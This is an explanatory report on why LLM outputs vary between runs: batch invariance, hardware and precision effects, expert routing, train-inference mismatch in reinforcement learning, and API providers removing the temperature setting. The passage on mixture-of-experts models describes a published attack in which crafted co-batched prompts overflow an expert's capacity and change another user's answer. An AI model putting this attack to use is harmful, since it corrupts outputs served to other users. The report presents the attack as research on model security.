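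Normalisation rescales each token's vector using the average of its squared entries. Ordinary software gives each vector to one core when there are many vectors, but splits vectors among cores when there are few. The fix is never to split them, which leaves some cores idle in small batches.

Most of the model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and standard libraries use a different routine for each size of problem. Thinking Machines Lab used one routine for all sizes, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library.

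Attention was harder to fix. It lets each token gather information from the tokens before it, so the sum runs over the whole text so far. Servers cache intermediate results for earlier tokens, and some software adds up the cached tokens separately from the new ones. If it works in blocks of 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens take three blocks and 48 new ones take two, but all 128 together would take only four. The researchers put the new tokens into the cache before starting the sum, so that the blocks are always the same.

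Attention over a long text also has to be split across several cores to be fast enough. Ordinary software bases the number of parts on how many cores are free, so a text of 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the parts instead, so the same text always becomes three parts of 256 tokens and one of 232, however busy the server is.

With these changes in place, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

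LMSYS then added the method to its program SGLang. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a test that ran Qwen3-8B on the same prompts 50 times in changing batches. In normal mode, one prompt produced as many as 18 different outputs, while in the new mode every prompt produced the same output each time.

### What exact repeatability costs

Thinking Machines Lab had Qwen3-8B write 1,000 short answers on one GPU. The run took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal settings, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. SGLang's batch-invariant version slowed inference by 34% on average with its two faster attention routines, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging.

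The slowdown also affects users who don't need repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that when a single deterministic request joins a batch, SGLang has to run the whole batch through the slower routines, which cut throughput by 56% in its test. The paper proposes generating text at full speed, checking it against a slower repeatable calculation, and going back to correct any mismatch. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to a fixed shape, so the fast routines always do the same work.

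The gap was wider for larger models running on several GPUs. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B on four H100 GPUs and found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal serving. The largest slowdowns occurred when requests arrived faster than the server could handle them. At loads each system could sustain, some deterministic modes still took at least twice as long as the researchers' own method.

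That method, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal serving. Many fast routines are already batch-invariant, but results can still vary because the software chooses among them based on the batch. Detent finds the few batch-dependent values that affect the choice and replaces them with constants tuned in advance for the expected traffic. If the traffic changes, the constants may no longer suit it. In the worst case, settings tuned for short chats took more than four times as long on long documents as settings tuned for those documents.

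Qi and colleagues' BlockLock makes output repeatable by fixing the batch size and the space each request takes up in the batch. One version was less than 1% slower than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard neural network library. The guarantee holds only while the batch size stays the same, whereas batch-invariant routines let it vary.

These results suggest that the overhead measured in 2025 came mostly from early software and is not inherent to repeatable inference. However, Xin et al. and Qi et al. each measured their own systems, and the overhead might be larger for a service with less predictable traffic.

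### The same model on different hardware

Batch invariance protects against only one kind of change between two greedy runs:

| What changes | What happens to the text |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, including the batch | Normally identical, apart from exceptions such as the default H100 attention routine |
| Other users' requests | Often differs, but stays identical with batch-invariant routines |
| Type of GPU | Differed on 31% to 100% of problems (Cooper and colleagues) |
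| 16-bit number format | Differed on 49% to 100% of prompts (*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*) |
| Model version | The weights are different, so there is no reason to expect the same text |

Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks using NVIDIA A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. They measured the share of problems for which at least two of the GPUs produced different greedy text. This share ranged from 31%, for Llama-3.2-3B on science questions, to 100%, for three of the twelve model-benchmark pairs. On a single type of GPU, where only the batch composition varied, the texts differed in at most 25% of comparisons.

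Software often chooses a different matrix routine for each type of GPU. The specialised circuits for matrix multiplication also round differently between GPU generations, and NVIDIA does not document how. Fixing the order of additions in software therefore doesn't guarantee identical results across generations if the program still uses those circuits.

One remedy is to calculate with more precision. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32, a 32-bit format. When Cooper and colleagues tested it, texts differed between GPU types on at most 0.51% of problems. But LayerCast only makes the errors smaller. Ten times more precision gives about ten times fewer reversals, and only exact agreement removes them all.

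Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, makes the sums exactly equal by using only the parts of the GPU that follow the international standard for rounding and by fixing the order of additions according to the shape of the problem. The matrix calculations matched bit for bit on all three processors, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. In eleven of the twelve combinations, every greedy text was the same on all three processors. In the twelfth, one token differed on the H100. The researchers traced the difference to the attention routine, which they had not replaced.

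The number of GPUs also matters, because splitting a model across more of them changes the order of its additions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* solves this by using the same order within each GPU and between them.

Some apparent hardware differences have simpler causes. The standard prompt format for Llama-3.2 includes the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different prompts. Cooper and colleagues saw differences of up to 37.6% from this alone, and holding the date constant eliminated them.

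People who run their own servers can control most of these conditions. Hydari and Iqbal point out that customers of a hosted service usually cannot, because the provider chooses the hardware, the batches and the model version, and setting a random seed does not control any of them.

### When the model chooses between experts

Many recent large models, including the Qwen3-235B of the Feynman experiment, use a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. This saves computation, but it also adds near-ties inside the network. If two experts have almost the same score, a rounding error can swap one for the other, and the two may give quite different results.

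In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the logits that two programs computed from the same weights and text. In an ordinary model, the differences were small, as expected from rounding errors. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were very large. Large differences were more common when the two programs chose different experts at more layers.

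Expert routing can also make one user's answer depend on another's request, even without rounding error. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert accepts per batch, so other users' tokens can fill an expert. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) used this to attack Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*. They searched at random for seven other prompts that would make the model answer "Solve the following equation: 1+1=" wrongly when all eight shared a batch. The prompts they found filled one expert, and the most probable next token changed from "2" to "1".

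Mixtral has no such limit by default, and the researchers had to add a tight one for the attack to work. The attack failed when each expert could take at least twice its average share of the tokens. Batch-invariant arithmetic would not prevent this kind of interference, because here the batch changes the calculation itself, not just its rounding.

### Reinforcement learning with mismatched arithmetic

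Exact repeatability matters most in reinforcement learning, where rounding differences can ruin a training run. Companies usually split this training between two programs. A fast serving program has the model write answers, and a training program recalculates the probability of each token and adjusts the weights. The simplest methods assume that both programs assign the same probabilities. If they don't, the trainer is learning from answers that a slightly different model wrote.

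*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B, run by the serving program, wrote "The problem states that". With the same weights, the training program gave a colon and a line break a higher probability than "that". The average difference between the two programs was small in the paper's tests, but for a few tokens the log-probabilities differed by about 1, so one program's probability was nearly three times the other's.

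Thinking Machines Lab compared three training runs on mathematics problems, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The lab tracked the KL divergence between the two programs, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 when they are identical.

| Training run | KL divergence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction for the mismatch | Spiked when the reward fell | Reward collapsed partway through |
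| Importance weighting | About 0.001, with occasional spikes | Trained smoothly |
| Identical arithmetic in both programs | 0 throughout | Trained smoothly |

Importance weighting multiplies each token's effect on the weights by the ratio of the training program's probability for that token to the serving program's, so tokens that the serving program produced too often count for less. In this comparison, the correction worked as well as exact arithmetic, so exactness was sufficient but not necessary. There was only one run of each type, so chance could have affected the result.

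Later experiments found the same kind of collapse in other setups. The zero-mismatch study trained Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, first with vLLM as the serving program and then with a program that matched the trainer exactly. The reward in the vLLM run fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while the exact run reached 0.753. Xin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and saw the reward fall from 0.733 to 0.436 with normal serving, while their exact version rose to 0.843. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) relays a report from the AI company Fireworks that the reward for the large model GLM-5.2 collapsed after about 20 steps, while a run with matching arithmetic stayed stable.

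Corrections have limits because a few tokens can have very large weights. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the serving program gives it 0.001, the token gets a weight of 500 and can dominate the update. Trainers usually cap the weights, which makes training steadier but adds some bias. Yu and colleagues based the cap on the model's confidence in each token, which gave the highest average score of the corrections they compared on three mixture-of-experts models. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) instead records which experts the serving program used and makes the training program use the same ones.

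Exact arithmetic avoids the need for a correction but used to be slow. The first version in vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* ran 2.4 times slower than ordinary training. Xin and colleagues measured smaller slowdowns in two training tests. Generating answers took 3% longer per token in one, and the whole process took 18% longer in the other.

Reinforcement learning needs varied answers, so it samples instead of decoding greedily. SGLang's deterministic mode makes this sampling repeatable by generating each request's random noise from that request's own seed, so the same prompt and seed give the same sample in any batch. Using this mode and matching settings in the training program, LMSYS trained Qwen3-8B twice and got identical curves. A researcher whose run collapses can then repeat it exactly and look for the step where it went wrong.

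## Google and Anthropic withdraw the temperature setting

Temperature 0 never made a shared service's output fully repeatable, and the largest providers now rarely offer it. Google advised against low temperatures in November 2025 and began ignoring the setting in July 2026. Anthropic started rejecting the setting in April 2026, and OpenAI had already dropped it from most of its reasoning models. These rules apply to the companies' application programming interfaces (APIs), which other people's software uses to send requests to a model.

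### From advice to an error message

OpenAI withdrew the temperature setting before Google and Anthropic did. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models do not support temperature and that direct requests that include it fail. However, one user's table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none".

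Google started by strongly recommending, in the *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* published with Gemini 3 Pro, that developers keep the temperature at its default of 1.0. Earlier models had often benefited from tuning the temperature, but with Gemini 3, a lower value could cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. Google told developers who had set low values for deterministic output to remove the setting from their code.

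In 2025, Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 accept either a temperature or a top-p value, but not both. With Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it stopped letting developers change either setting. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Current versions of Anthropic's Python library no longer define these settings, so code that passes them fails before it sends a request. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic was still telling developers in November 2026 to leave out all three.

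Google followed on July 21, 2026 with Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores custom sampling values. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the defaults as a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. Google applied the change to all later Gemini releases and warned that future generations would return an error instead. Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August, still ignores the settings, according to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

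OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless reasoning effort is "none", a level that the two strongest GPT-6 models do not have.

| Models | A request for temperature 0 | Main control that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later, Claude Fable 5.2 | Returns an error | Effort, with five levels on current models |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash | Has no effect | Thinking level |
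| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported | Reasoning effort, from "low" up |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Possible only with reasoning off | Reasoning effort, including "none" |

Ignoring a setting can do more damage than rejecting it, because no error alerts the developer. A program that still sends temperature 0 to Gemini 3.6 Flash keeps working, but the model samples at a temperature of 1. The same thing can happen with models that reject the setting, if an intermediary removes it from the request. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, drops the three settings for Claude Opus 4.7, so the request succeeds. The gateway in *Wrong and More Confident* did the same with OpenAI's reasoning models.

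### The reasons given, and some that might apply

Google explained in its November 2025 guide that it had optimized Gemini 3's reasoning for the default temperature of 1.0. This fits the evidence that long chains of thought loop more at low temperatures. But 1.0 may not be best for every reasoning model, since DeepSeek recommended 0.6 for R1. Gemini's default probably suits it because Google trained it at or near that temperature, though Google does not say so.

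Google gave no further reason when it announced the July change in its developer guide. Anthropic gives none in its migration guide, and OpenAI only lists the settings as unsupported. Anthropic does tell anyone who used temperature 0 for determinism that "it never guaranteed identical outputs on prior models".

That is true, but temperature 0 did give a good deal of consistency. When Xin and colleagues changed the load on a server, the wording of greedy answers often changed but the final result rarely did. Anthropic's remark corrects a misunderstanding about the setting but doesn't explain why the company removed it.

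Looping doesn't fully explain the withdrawal, because the companies also removed the temperature setting for uses where models reason little or not at all. Opus 4.7 answers without a chain of thought unless a developer asks for one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite thinks minimally by default, and Google recommends that level for classification and for extracting data from documents. Greedy decoding usually does as well as sampling, or slightly better, on short answers of this kind.

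Watermarking is another possible motive. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise a model's output, and many designs embed it in the random draws that pick the tokens. Greedy decoding uses no draws, and at a low temperature the draws seldom affect the choice. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) says that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack the company's watermark if the request changed temperature, top-p or top-k. That note appeared more than six months after Opus 4.7, so it is weak evidence about the original decision.

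A company may also fix the sampler to have fewer configurations to test. Developers have suggested safety as another motive, since a high temperature makes rare outputs more likely, but both explanations are guesses.

### Effort levels, instructions and schemas

The companies suggest replacements for temperature. Anthropic recommends prompting and offers effort levels from "low" to "max", which control how deeply the model thinks. Google offers thinking levels, and Google Cloud says developers can "control determinism" with these and with output schemas. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google recommends a system instruction with explicit rules "to improve determinism".

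None of these is greedy decoding, because the program still draws each token at random. Effort mostly changes how many tokens the model writes. If one position in five is uncertain, as in Qwen3-8B's reasoning, a chain of 1,000 tokens has about 200 places where a draw could change the text, and a chain of 10,000 has about 2,000. More thinking may still make the final answer more consistent if different chains arrive at the same correct answer. Google Cloud does not say which level gives the most consistent answers.

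An output schema describes the form an answer must take, such as a record with a field called "sentiment" that can contain only "positive" or "negative". Providers usually enforce a schema by blocking any token that would break it. The brackets and the field name are then the same every time, because nothing else fits. The model still samples the label, though. If it gives "positive" a probability of 70% and "negative" 30%, it will write "negative" in about three answers out of ten, all correctly formatted. Greedy decoding would choose "positive" every time.

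Instructions come closer to greedy decoding because they change the probabilities. Suppose a rule about borderline cases raises the probability of "positive" from 70% to 95%. A top-p of 0.95, the default for Gemini 3.6 Flash, would then keep only that label, so the result at that position would match greedy decoding. This is an argument for better prompts on narrow tasks. However, a user cannot easily tell whether an instruction has raised the probability that far, and no instruction can do it at every position of a long answer.

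Another substitute for greedy decoding is to sample several answers and take a majority vote. If the model gives a label 70% of the time, the vote picks that label 84% of the time with five answers and 98% of the time with 25. Sampling 25 answers costs 25 times as much as sampling one, and voting works only when a program can compare the answers.

The companies' other rules prevent users from rebuilding greedy decoding themselves by requesting the probabilities of the next token, choosing the most likely one, and sending the text back for the model to continue. OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Google and Anthropic reject requests that end with a partly written answer for the model to complete.

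### Developers' objections

When OpenAI released GPT-5 without a temperature setting, developers complained in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. One who worked in healthcare said that limiting the variability of responses was valuable for controlling clinical risk. Another found GPT-5 very poor at storytelling and preferred a chat version that still accepted the setting.

The longest objection to Google's change is a paying customer's post on the company's forum, *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*. The customer wanted low temperatures for customer service, data extraction and code, and higher ones for marketing copy and fiction. The customer also argued that safety researchers need to test a model at different temperatures, and that removing a standard setting without months of notice makes a platform hard to build on, and proposed restoring the setting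 for verified, paying developers.

Parts of this case are weak. The author wanted temperature 0 to guarantee identical code for automated tests, but hosted services did not guarantee identical output at that setting. A table in the post lists Claude Opus 4.8 as having full control over temperature, although Anthropic had announced that the model returns the same error as Opus 4.7. The post was therefore wrong to claim that Gemini was the only major API without the setting. The complaint about creative work is stronger because it does not depend on repeatability. Developers who want more variety than the default gives have lost the direct way to get it.

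The thread contains only one reply from Google, reported second-hand. A user said that a Google developer, announcing the change on X, had suggested writing better prompts. The user called this absurd and said they were moving their projects to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that still accepts temperature and top-p.

Some developers learned of Anthropic's change when Opus 4.7, which they accessed through Amazon's Bedrock service, stopped working in the code editor Cursor. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor replied that its software was still sending a temperature and called this a bug on its side.

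### What researchers can still control

Researchers have often set the temperature to 0 when using a model to label texts or grade answers, but many of the newest commercial models don't allow this. *Audit Without Verification* (2026), which tests whether one model can check the work of others, set a temperature of 0.7 for the agents it built on GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 at their providers' defaults because neither accepted the setting. Researchers comparing such models cannot separate differences in ability from differences in decoding.

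Grading has a similar problem. Safety tests often use a second model to pass or fail the first one's answers, and these verdicts may decide whether a system goes into use. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examines the common assumption that temperature 0 makes the verdicts reproducible, and concludes that controlling the temperature is necessary but not enough. Researchers can't control it at all when the grading model rejects the setting.

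Greedy decoding is now mainly an option for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run with any decoding rule. Older commercial models and some OpenAI models with reasoning off still accept temperature 0, but the strongest commercial systems do not. Even an open-weight model may not give reproducible results when someone else runs it. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie classified sentences from British party manifestos through OpenRouter, which can send each request to a different host. They found that choosing an open-weight model and setting the temperature to 0 was not enough to ensure reproducibility.

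The economist Lars Vilhuber and five co-authors address the problem for economics and finance. *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) traces the variation between runs to deliberate sampling, silent model updates, rounding and expert routing. Temperature 0 removes only the sampling. The paper concludes that researchers generally cannot reproduce results exactly through a company's API, and that running an open-weight model locally gives them more control, though results still depend on the hardware and software.

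They tested the consequences by having models classify the sentiment of corporate filings and then using the labels in regressions, which estimate how one quantity changes with another. Suppose half the filings are truly positive, and shares in those companies later return 2 percentage points more than shares in the others. If the model mislabels 10% of each group and its errors are unrelated to returns, 10% of the filings under each label are misclassified, and the measured difference shrinks to 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 percentage points.

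Greedy decoding can have the same 10% error rate. On a stable setup it would repeat its errors on every run, so the researcher would get 1.6 each time and might take the agreement as a sign of accuracy. With sampling, some errors fall on different filings in each run, so the estimate varies and shows part of the uncertainty. Even then, repeated runs cannot reveal errors the model makes every time.

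Coqueret and colleagues therefore recommend treating a model's output as a draw from a distribution instead of a fixed measurement. They propose a reporting standard for articles and replication packages (the files that let others repeat a study), along with guidance for authors and journals' data editors.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) sets out a similar guideline. Researchers should report the exact model version, prompt, temperature and other sampling settings, software and date of access. They should also run each task several times, with more runs where results vary more, and report the variation. A replication succeeds if its estimates fall within margins fixed in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original mean. If a study reported an average accuracy of 82% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the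 replication's average would need to fall between 79% and 85%. The guideline includes similar margins for the spread of results, disagreement over individual items and regression coefficients.

A study that uses one of the restricted models can meet this standard without greedy decoding, because the standard doesn't require identical labels. But the researchers have to pay for repeated runs, which had seemed unnecessary at temperature 0.
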